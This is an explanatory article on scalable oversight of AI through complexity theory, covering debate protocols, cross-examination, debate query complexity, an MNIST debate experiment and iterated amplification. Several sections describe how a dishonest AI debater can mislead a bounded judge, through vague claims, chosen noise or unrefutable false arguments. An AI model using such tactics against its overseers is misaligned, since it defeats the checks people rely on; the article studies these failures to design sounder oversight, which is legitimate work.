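# Complexity-theoretic criteria for oversight that scales with a bounded human judge

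## Bounded judges, provers and the complexity classes used to compare them

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for a person to check directly. The problem arises in training as well as in use, because developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that people judge to be good, and where people judge wrongly, the model learns the wrong behaviour. Debate, iterated amplification and prover-verifier protocols are proposals for using strong AI models to help a weak judge reach sound judgements. Researchers can use computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to state what such a protocol can achieve and sometimes to prove it.

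Suppose an AI model drafts a supply contract of 2,000 clauses, and a lawyer must approve it or send it back. Some flaws lie within a single clause, and careful reading will find them. Others appear only when two distant clauses conflict. The contract has 1,999,000 pairs of clauses, so at a minute per pair, checking them all would take the lawyer about 17 years of full-time work. There are 1.3 billion triples. Large code changes pose the same problem, because a function that is harmless alone can open a security hole when another function calls it. Yet anyone who already knew of a conflict in the contract could show the lawyer the two clauses in a minute. Oversight protocols try to exploit this difference between finding a flaw and recognising it. But the best-informed helper may be the model that wrote the contract, or a similar one, and the lawyer has no particular reason to trust either.

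*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) models the human judge as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm that takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false. The paper puts no limit on the AI models' computing power, so the judge is the only bottleneck.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*. For an input of 100 symbols, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, or a millisecond on a machine that does a billion steps a second. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 40 trillion years on the same machine. Theorists also like the definition because a polynomial-time procedure that calls another one as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time, and because the choice of computer makes almost no difference to which algorithms qualify.

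A polynomial-time judge is a rather generous model of a person. Checking every pair of clauses takes about *n*² steps, which is polynomial but would still take a person 17 years. The model also leaves out fatigue, bias and misunderstanding, and Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as "analogies only". It does capture the asymmetry between judge and prover. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this asymmetry in similar terms, with a trusted verifier with bounded computation as the weaker party and an untrusted prover as the stronger one. The agenda lists what theory might settle about a protocol: when its equilibria are desirable, when success is provably impossible, and how large its errors can be.

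### From P to NEXP

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that can be asked about infinitely many possible inputs, such as "does this map contain a route between these two towns shorter than this distance?" A complexity class is a set of decision problems solvable with a stated amount of resources. Six classes matter here.

P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, including the route question. These are the problems the judge can decide alone.

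NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short proof, or witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Somebody who has found such a group can prove it exists by listing the names, and the judge can check the list by looking up 44,850 pairs. Finding a group is much harder, because even a million users form more than 10¹¹⁸⁵ groups of 300, and no known algorithm does significantly better than trying them all. (Strictly, the NP problem is the general one, in which the size of the group is part of the input.) Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, meaning that a fast algorithm for any of them would yield a fast algorithm for all. Theorists call these problems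 NP-complete. The definition of NP doesn't require no-answers to have short proofs, and nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that no such group exists.

The polynomial hierarchy extends NP by letting "there exists" and "for all" alternate a fixed number of times. For example, a buyer might want to know whether a contract can be worded in ten pages so that no sequence of moves by the supplier leaves the buyer owing more than a million dollars. Given one wording and one sequence of moves, working out the debt is easy. The buyer's question has the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question, *x* the wording, *y* the supplier's moves and *H* the easy check, so it is on the second level of the hierarchy, one above NP. Irving and colleagues compare these levels to ways of training a model. They match P to supervised learning, where people supply the answers, and NP to reinforcement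 learning, where people only judge them. They match the second level to a game in which one model proposes and another objects.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The usual example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A program can explore every line of play while storing only the current one, erasing moves as it backs up. The statement that a player can force a win alternates between "there exists" and "for all" with each move, so the number of alternations can grow with the input. PSPACE is also the class of problems that a polynomial-time judge can decide with a debate between two unlimited provers.

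EXP allows exponential time, and therefore exponential memory. Chess on an *n*-by-*n* board with no limit on moves is in EXP because a program can list every possible position, a number exponential in the size of the board, and work backwards from the checkmates. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that every method for solving this problem takes exponential time.

NEXP is related to EXP as NP is to P. Its yes-answers have proofs of exponential length, which take exponential time to check. For example, suppose a telephone company has a short program that describes which of 2ⁿ radio masts interfere with each other, and wants to know whether it can give each mast one of three frequencies so that no two interfering masts share one. The question is as short as the program, but a full assignment lists 2ⁿ frequencies, which is too many for a polynomial-time judge to read.

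### Which classes are known to differ

Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ polynomial hierarchy ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP

Most of the steps are immediate. For instance, a judge who can decide a problem alone can ignore the witness. The step from PSPACE to EXP holds because a machine with *m* bits of memory has about 2ᵐ possible states and would loop forever if it returned to one, so if it halts, it does so within exponential time.

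Proving that the classes differ is much harder. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, established that a large enough increase in time always makes more problems solvable. It follows that P ≠ EXP, and a later version for problems with witnesses gives NP ≠ NEXP. Since P and EXP differ, at least one of the four inclusions between them must be strict, but nobody has proved which. Irving and colleagues describe the class of counting problems known as #P as strictly smaller than PSPACE, as though it were proved. That is also a conjecture, and a proof of it would separate P from PSPACE.

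Such statements now need a date, because AI systems settled a very large number of open problems in autumn 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central hypothesis about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the manuscripts brought P versus NP any closer to being resolved.

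Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about satisfying a logical formula, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, which has an exponent of order *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). That exponent is less than any fixed fraction of *n* once *n* is large enough, but the running time is still far longer than polynomial. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is simply an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers any input that a computer could hold.

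On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proofs show that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains why this result does not carry over to the traditional classes. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and the proofs provide no technique for separating those classes.

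P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. Nobody had proved that NP differs from the polynomial hierarchy, or EXP from NEXP, either, because each proof would imply P ≠ NP. The evidence that P and PSPACE had not been separated is less direct. Fortnow's remark in late November about the lack of a technique would make little sense if somebody had already separated them.

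Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, for informal reasons. Gasarch lists some in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), in a passage he wrote two years earlier: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, and such an algorithm would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. The first reason looks weaker than it did, since the exponential time hypothesis had also long resisted attack before it was refuted. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. The refutation had lowered it from 97% to 95%, and the VP ≠ VNP result had then raised it by a point. Experts disagree more about when a proof might come. Fortnow expects none in his lifetime "by man or machine", while Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), now feels that one "is not far".

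A theorem that some protocol lets a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE holds whether or not these conjectures are true, but its value for oversight depends on them. If P equalled PSPACE, the judge could in principle decide the same problems alone, and the provers would add nothing. The case for a protocol that reaches EXP or NEXP is stronger, because both classes are proven to contain problems that an unaided polynomial-time judge cannot decide.

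A second reason not to rely too heavily on the classes is that they describe the worst case, on inputs of unlimited size. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run in practice, and that P ≠ NP is compatible with software that does well on the instances people care about. A task's complexity class is therefore only a rough guide to whether a real judge could manage it.

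### Checking a factor, and what counts as a proof

A judge working alone to decide whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 85 might try the primes in order and would succeed at the twenty-third attempt, with 83. If a prover names 83, the judge needs only one division to confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97. This difference in work grows quickly with the size of the number. Confirming that two 300-digit primes multiply to a given 600-digit number takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications by the school method, while finding them by trial division could mean trying more than 10²⁹⁷ primes. Much faster factoring methods exist, but nobody has published one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

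The restriction to yes-or-no questions is a minor limitation. Someone who can get reliable answers to "is there a factor between 2 and *k*?" can find the smallest prime factor of 8,051 in at most seven questions by halving the range each time.

Two properties make the exchange trustworthy. Completeness means that when the claim is true, an honest prover has at least one strategy that gets the judge to accept it; here, naming 83 is enough. Soundness means that when the claim is false, the judge rejects it, except with small probability, whatever strategy the prover uses. If the question had been about factors up to 80, any number the prover named would have failed the division check. Soundness holds even if the prover is far cleverer than the judge and wants to deceive it. The notion suits the oversight of AI because soundness does not depend on the prover's motives.

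For factoring, the prover can also establish a "no" by giving the complete factorisation, 83 × 97. The judge then confirms that both numbers are prime, which also takes polynomial time. For many other problems, nobody knows a short written proof of a negative answer, but an interactive proof can help. In an interactive proof, the judge and prover exchange messages, and the judge may toss coins and choose its questions accordingly. In a standard illustration, the judge cannot tell red from green, and the prover claims that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The judge holds the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them according to a hidden coin toss, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, a prover with normal sight is right every time. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a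 row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers give the judge good evidence that the colours differ.

Formally, the judge must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 when the prover is honest, and a false claim with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the protocol can make both error probabilities arbitrarily small. Under the usual conjectures, interaction adds a great deal of power, because the problems that have interactive proofs with one unlimited prover are exactly those in PSPACE. In November 2026 Yupan Liu proved that two messages are enough to reach PSPACE if the parties can exchange quantum information. Aaronson says this result would have ranked among the year's best as recently as 2025.

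Arithmetic is a convenient example because the judge can check it with a known procedure, but nobody has a program for deciding whether a contract clause is fair. Theorists represent judgements like this by an oracle, a black box that answers each question in a single step. An algorithm can consult the oracle but cannot reason from its inner workings. One consequence is that P equals NP relative to some oracles but not others. An oracle also lets theorists measure human effort by the number of oracle queries a protocol makes.

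When two provers compete, theorists often reason about equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. For example, Alice answers the question about factors of 8,051 up to 85, and Bob can object. The judge accepts "yes" only if Alice names a factor, and accepts "no" unless Bob names one. If Alice answers "no" and Bob stays silent, Alice wins, but this is not an equilibrium because Bob could win by saying "83". If Alice answers "yes, 83", the result is an equilibrium because Bob has no winning reply and Alice has no reason to change.

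If we replace 8,051 with a 600-digit number whose factors Alice knows and Bob cannot find, Alice wins whether her answer is true or false. Both answers are equilibria among the strategies the players can carry out, and the judge may hear either one. Because the payoffs are identical, the players' incentives do not favor the true answer.

### Five criteria for comparing protocols

AISI's agenda describes the existing debate protocols as all "insufficient in at least some way", and improvements in one respect have tended to make protocols worse in another. Comparing protocols on five criteria shows these trade-offs.

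1. The class of problems reached. A judge alone reaches P, and a judge who checks a written witness reaches NP. Larger is better, other things being equal, with the reservation that a class describes worst cases.

2. The judge's time and the number of human judgements. "Polynomial" is too coarse for a person, as the 17 years of clause-checking show. It matters whether a protocol needs three human answers or three million. Irving and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the human's verdicts, which saves time but makes the outcome depend on the quality of the predictions.

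3. The honest prover's cost. Checking a factor is cheap for the judge, and the prover still has to find it. A theorem about unlimited provers may describe an honest strategy that no trainable model could follow. Irving and colleagues do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

4. Whether some prover must be honest. Soundness in the factor check holds against any prover at all. In the game between Alice and Bob, the judge relies on Bob to expose a false "no", so the guarantee fails if Bob is unable or unwilling to do it. Irving and colleagues' central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, is in their own account an empirical matter for any particular setting.

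5. Which equilibrium the guarantee concerns. A theorem may cover every equilibrium of a game or only establish that a good one exists, and in the second case training could settle on another. It may also assume players who can find their best move, when real models can at most approximate it. Irving and colleagues list as a hope, separate from their central claim, that training by self-play (a model competing against copies of itself) will come close to an equilibrium and stay there.

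## Debate between two unlimited provers

The debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed allows more replies than Alice and Bob's dispute over the factors of 8,051, which ended after one. Two AI models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The judge follows a plain instruction, such as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters choose their own answers and may give the same one. Developers would run full debates during training, and afterwards they could stop at the opening answers.

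Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. A full comparison would cover every destination and every consideration, but the debate follows only one line of argument, which each debater has a reason to steer towards the other's weakest point.

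Two rules keep debates this short. First, a debater who abandons an argument loses. If Alice responded to "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. Second, a debater loses if a single flaw is proven, even if their other points are sound. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, teams lose credit for points they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues suspect that human judges may find the single-flaw rule unintuitive, and may still be swayed by a debater's more emotional point after seeing the weaker one refuted.

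The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar must answer every objection and the opponent needs only one that has no answer. If the claim is right, there is some hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. A version of the claim is a theorem when the judge is limited to polynomial time and the debaters have unlimited computation.

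### From no statements to polynomially many

Let *H* be the judge's algorithm and *q* the question. With no statements from the debaters, the judge computes *H*(*q*) alone, and the game can solve problems in P. A single statement *x* from Alice acts as a witness, so the game can solve problems in NP, which have the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*).

If Bob may reply with *y*, Alice needs a statement *x* that wins against every possible reply. The formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), as in the buyer's question about the ten-page contract, and the game reaches Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Bob's reply can save the judge a lot of work. If the traveller can compare any two destinations, she would need 999,999 comparisons to find the best of a million on her own, but only one with Alice and Bob's help. Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if there is one, and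 the traveller compares the two. Bob has no winning reply only when Alice has named the best destination.

A third statement lets Alice answer Bob's objection, which gives ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*), and each further turn adds a quantifier and a level of the polynomial hierarchy. These results long predate AI debate. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits Stockmeyer and Wrathall with essentially proving in 1976 that debates with a constant number of turns *k* match the *k*th level of the hierarchy. In the same year, Chandra and Stockmeyer showed that debates match PSPACE when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) describes a setting that applies almost unchanged to AI, in which two players without computational limits argue opposite sides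 of a question and a polynomial-time referee reads the transcript and rules. Irving and colleagues added the proposal to train AI models this way.

### Why debate reaches exactly PSPACE

Debate cannot help the judge solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program can work out who wins under best play by searching through the possible debates, storing only one polynomial-length transcript at a time.

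The proof that debate gets as far as PSPACE uses quantified Boolean formulas. These are formulas whose variables are either true or false, with a "there exists" or a "for all" in front for each variable. A small example is

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*: (*x* ∨ *y*) ∧ (¬*y* ∨ *z*) ∧ (*y* ∨ ¬*z*)

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Alice sets the ∃ variables and wants the formula to come out true, while Bob sets the ∀ variables and wants it to come out false. They move in the order of the quantifiers. Alice sets *x* to true, which satisfies the first bracket. The other two brackets both hold only when *y* and *z* are equal, so she waits for Bob to set *y* and copies him. She can win whatever he does, and that is what it means for the formula to be true. If *z* came before *y*, Bob would see her choice and make the opposite one, and the formula would be false. In either case the judge only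 has to fill in the values and check the brackets.

A polynomial-time program can translate any problem in PSPACE into a formula of this kind, and the translation follows the pattern of a debate. Suppose a computer with 1,000 bits of memory runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and Alice claims it ends by printing "yes". She writes down the contents of its memory at the halfway point. If her claim is false, at least one half of the run must contain an error, and Bob picks such a half. Alice then does the same for the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Alice has written 1,000 memory states of 1,000 bits each, so the transcript is about a million bits long. In the formula, her midpoints become ∃ variables and Bob's choices become ∀ variables.

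For every question in PSPACE, the debater defending the true answer has a strategy that beats anything the other can do. The judge need not know which debater that is. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a model may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. They also doubt that an AI model's advantage over people will consist mainly of computing power. They argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-complete problems, let alone PSPACE-complete ones. An AI model that seems to do so has probably learned something about which cases tend to occur in the world.

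### Counting primes by halving the range

The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge asks her to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. In the table, [8, 16) means the numbers from 8 up to but not including 16.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
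|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 16) | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | [8, 16) |
| [8, 16) | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | [12, 16) |
| [12, 16) | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | [14, 16) |
| [14, 16) | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put her error elsewhere, for example by claiming five primes in the lower half and two in the upper. But her two counts have to add up to seven and the true ones add up to six, so at least one of hers is always wrong. If she had said six at the start, she could have given the true count at every split, and Bob would have had no winning reply.

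The judge did four additions and tested one number. Each round halves the range, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers shrinks to one number after *n* rounds. A million numbers take about 20 rounds, and 2³⁰⁰ numbers take 300.

The debaters do far more work than the judge. To pick the false half, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, which is more than 10⁴⁵ for *n* = 300. If Bob picked halves at random and Alice kept her error in one half each time, he would follow it to the end with probability 1/16 in the example and less than one in a million over 20 rounds. An unlimited Bob never has to guess, because he can count the primes. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) recount in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that when the debaters are limited, one side can produce a false argument that the other cannot feasibly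 refute.

Halving also works for simulations. If Alice reports where a simulated planet will be after a million time steps, she and Bob can narrow their dispute to a single step in about 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues point out that this fails when each step includes random noise, because a dishonest Alice could choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. Making the random numbers part of the question restores the theorem, but they expect that no practical model could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated system is chaotic.

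### Cross-examination

Halving relies on Alice's claims having a fixed meaning. Suppose she can leave her ranges vague, and says there are six primes between 0 and 13 and one between 13 and 16, making seven. Each claim is true if its range includes 13, but the total is wrong because she has counted 13 twice. Whichever claim Bob disputes, she says that 13 belongs to that range. In this small case, Bob could ask her which range includes 13 before he chooses. But when the object under debate is too large to fit in the transcript, any description short enough for the judge leaves room for reinterpretation.

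*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) traces a remedy called cross-examination to 2020 work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formally defines it. Under its rules, the judge and both debaters can question independent copies of either debater, the copies cannot communicate, and the judge can read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it.

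In the example of the telephone company with 2ⁿ radio masts, Alice claims that three frequencies are enough to ensure that no two interfering masts share one. For *n* = 300, a list of every mast's frequency would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

1. Bob names two masts to the judge, out of Alice's hearing.
2. The judge asks one copy of Alice for the frequency of the first mast, and a different copy for the frequency of the second.
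3. The judge runs the company's program on the two masts. If they interfere and the copies gave the same frequency, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

Without separate copies, Alice could hear the second question and choose a frequency different from her first answer. Each copy hears only one question and must answer from that alone, so Alice's strategy amounts to a complete, unwritten list of frequencies. If three frequencies are not enough, every list gives the same frequency to some pair of interfering masts, and Bob names that pair. If three are enough, an honest Alice wins, provided that all her copies use the same valid list, such as the first in alphabetical order.

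Alice might try to avoid detection by having each copy answer at random. There are only three frequencies, so the most likely answer for any mast has a probability of at least 1/3. If no valid list exists, some pair of interfering masts must share the same most likely answer. When the judge asks about that pair, the copies clash with probability at least 1/9, provided they make their random choices independently. If the judge repeats the test with 40 pairs of fresh copies, the chance of never seeing a clash is below 1%.

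A polynomial-time program can translate every problem in NEXP into a question about masts like this one, so a judge who can cross-examine can decide every such problem. The judge still reads little. For *n* = 300, naming two masts takes 600 bits, and the answers take a few more.

This argument gives a lower bound on what cross-examination can do. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which sorts debate and several other proposals by the classes they reach, states that its proofs give only lower bounds. Tight results exist for a similar game, which Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) studied in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*. Its players have imperfect recall, so they may have to move without remembering what happened earlier. A copy of Alice that has not heard the other copies' answers is in much the same position. Such games decide exactly the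 problems in NEXP if only the player arguing for "yes" has imperfect recall, and exactly those in coNEXP, the class with yes and no exchanged, if only the player arguing for "no" does. When both players remember everything but cannot see all of each other's moves, the class drops to EXP, provided that the game can have polynomially many rounds.

Cross-examination is hard to arrange with human witnesses, who remember what they said. It is easier with AI models, because an operator can run the same model several times from the same starting point and keep the runs separate. Bob's task is harder, because he has to know how Alice's copies would answer about 2ⁿ masts, or at least where two of the answers would conflict. Being a copy of the same model may help him predict her answers, but finding one conflicting pair among so many could still take more computation than any real model can do.

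### How much of the debate the judge must read

A polynomial-length transcript can still be a million bits long, as it was for the computer with 1,000 bits of memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore asked how little of a debate the judge can read and still be sure of the right answer. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits she must inspect in the input and transcript combined.

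The main tool applies to circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn two bits into one. Suppose a circuit has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, and Alice claims that it outputs 0 on a certain input.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, more than a million bits in all.
2. Bob writes the number of a gate he disputes, which takes 20 bits.
3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, then looks up the output that Alice gave for that gate and the two bits that feed into it.
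4. If the output does not follow from those two bits, Bob wins. He also wins if he has pointed to the final gate and Alice's own record gives it a 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

The judge has read 23 bits. For a circuit of *s* gates, the bound is log₂(*s*) + 3. If the true output is 1, Bob can always find a gate that lets him win, because Alice has either recorded the 1 or recorded at least one wrong value. In the second case, Bob goes through the gates in order and stops at the first wrong value. That gate's inputs are correct, so Alice's recorded output cannot follow from them. If Alice's claim is true and her record is accurate, Bob cannot win with any gate.

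Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this cross-examination, although it needs no copies. Alice commits herself by writing everything down before Bob speaks.

The same technique can shorten the judge's own work. In any debate of polynomial length, the judge's procedure for deciding the winner can be expressed as a circuit. She has Alice write out every gate of the circuit and Bob point to an error, instead of running the procedure herself. The circuit has polynomial size, so the logarithm of its size is O(log *n*), and O(log *n*) bits are therefore enough for every problem in PSPACE.

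The result also holds in reverse, with one adjustment. Across all possible answers, a judge who reads *a* log₂ *n* bits can reach at most about *n*ᵃ different places in the input and transcript. The debaters can drop the rounds she would never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A polynomial-size table can then list where she looks next after each possible sequence of bits. Because the table may differ for each input length, the class that matches O(log *n*) exactly is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the input length.

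A million-bit input needs at least 20 queries if the answer depends on every bit, since fewer could not reach a million different places. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 are enough however complex the problem, but this is too optimistic as a general figure because the upper bound grows with the size of the circuit that decides the debate. If that circuit had *n*³ gates, or 10¹⁸ for a million-bit input, the bound would be 63 queries. This is still very few, and it would be hard to prove that any particular problem in NP needs many more. Even a proof that one needs log₂ *n* + 6 queries would imply that it requires circuits of at least 8*n* gates, whereas the best lower bound the paper cites for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

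An older theorem counts different things, which makes it seem better at first. Feigenbaum reports that she, Condon, Lund and Shor proved that a judge who tosses coins can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long it is. The judge can also read the whole input without adding to that count, and she accepts a small, fixed probability of error. The debaters have to write their moves in a special code that spreads the effects of any cheating across the transcript. A theorist can require algorithms to use such a code, but it is difficult to see how anyone would write an argument about a contract in one.

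Debate Query Complexity leaves out most of the work in a debate, including the million bits that Alice writes and the computation that she and Bob need to write and check them. It also doesn't measure how hard each question is for the judge. In the circuit debate, the judge only has to compare three bits with the rule for an AND or an OR gate. Bob could name two of the 2,000 clauses in the lawyer's contract with 22 bits, but deciding whether they conflict might take the lawyer a minute or a week of research. The circuit debate also assumes that everyone agrees on the wiring, so the judge knows which two bits should feed into gate 700,000, but there is no such diagram for judgements of fairness. The open problems listed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues include debaters with limited computing power, judges whose workings the debaters cannot inspect, and questions about human values.

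### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak for serious debates in English, so Irving and colleagues tried the game on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. The researchers first trained it on randomly chosen nonzero pixels, and it identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

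They then assigned one debater to argue for the true digit and the other to argue for a false one. Both debaters could see the whole image. Each announced its digit, and they took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time until the judge had seen six, or four in the shorter version. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge then rated more likely. For every image, the researchers ran a separate game for each of the nine possible false digits, and they counted the image as a win for the honest debater only if it won all nine games.

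| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The comparison between the last two columns is the most relevant to the theory. In the uncommitted version, the liar won if the judge favoured any wrong digit, so it could change which digit it argued for as the pixels appeared. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, the honest debater won only 51.0% of the time, barely better than the judge did with random pixels. When the liar had to commit to one digit, that figure rose to 83.8%. The honest debater can then choose pixels that count against that digit, much as Bob can challenge Alice's claim once she has said how many primes lie in each half.

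The experiment is good evidence that an honest debater can have an advantage before a weak judge when both sides play well. It provides little evidence about whether training would produce such play, because the researchers did not train the debaters but chose each move by a tree search with 10,000 simulated continuations and full access to the judge. This makes the debaters more like the theorem's unlimited provers than like a model that has learned to debate. The comparison with random pixels also does not show how much of the gain came from having an opponent. A single honest helper choosing informative pixels might have raised the judge's accuracy too, but the paper reports no such test.

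The debaters chose which pixels to show but could not lie about them, so the judge never had to decide whether evidence was genuine. The rules about evidence still affected who won. Most successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, and it was especially easy to persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. The best evidence that a digit is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, which the honest debater was not allowed to show.

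## Iterated amplification and other recursive schemes

In iterated amplification, a person works on a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, and developers train the model to give the answer the person reaches. Unlike the judge in a debate, the person has no opponent to expose a false answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transit system. A person's snap judgement may be poor, and waiting to see how each system performs would take about ten years. But the person could ask one copy of the model to compare the costs and another to look for risks, and then weigh the answers. The person can split these questions further, for instance into construction and maintenance costs.

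Training repeats a loop:

1. A person receives a question and puts a subquestion to the current model.
2. After reading the reply, the person puts another subquestion to a fresh copy, and so on up to a fixed number, and then answers the original question.
3. The developers train the model to produce that answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
4. The person starts again with the improved model as the assistant.

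At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those, which lets the person answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns those too. The scheme works only if a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone, even if only slightly. Christiano and colleagues expect this to hold because organisations often outperform their individual members, and copies of a model would not have the internal politics that organisations do.

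### HCH, the limit of the loop

Let *H*(*q*, *M*) be the answer a person gives to question *q* with access to model *M*. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(*M*) for the person and model working together, and "imitative amplification" for repeatedly training *M* to copy Amp(*M*). If the training succeeds perfectly, *M*(*q*) = *H*(*q*, *M*) for every question *q*.

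Such a model imitates a person who can consult the model, which imitates a person who can consult the model, and so on. In 2016 Christiano named this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is in effect a tree of people, each of whom can pass questions to people one level below. The trained model need not contain anything like this tree. Christiano and colleagues use only one level at a time to generate training data, and the model may learn shortcuts.

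The equation does not guarantee that the answers are right. Suppose the person works out 12 − 7 by asking the model which number plus 7 makes 12, and answers the second question by asking the model what 12 − 7 is. If the model outputs 4 for both, the person will also answer 4 to both, so the model imitates the person perfectly. To prevent this circularity, each subquestion must be simpler than the question it came from, so that every chain ends in a question the person can answer alone. This is easy to arrange in arithmetic, but it is much less clear what counts as a simpler question about a transit system.

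### Polynomial depth and PSPACE

HCH can evaluate the formula that Alice and Bob played as a game:

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*: (*x* ∨ *y*) ∧ (¬*y* ∨ *z*) ∧ (*y* ∨ ¬*z*)

The person at the top asks two people whether the rest of the formula is true, one with *x* set to true and the other with *x* set to false. Because the first quantifier is "there exists", one "yes" is enough. Each of them does the same for *y*, but needs "yes" from both helpers because the quantifier is "for all". After one more level no variables remain, and the eight people at the bottom only have to check the brackets. The tree contains 15 people.

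With 100 variables, the tree would contain more than 10³⁰ people but have only 101 levels. Each person does no more than fill in a value, ask two questions and combine the replies. Since every problem in PSPACE translates into a formula of this kind, HCH can decide all of PSPACE with polynomial-time people and polynomial depth. As with debate, it cannot decide problems outside PSPACE at polynomial depth, because a program could explore the tree one branch at a time in polynomial memory.

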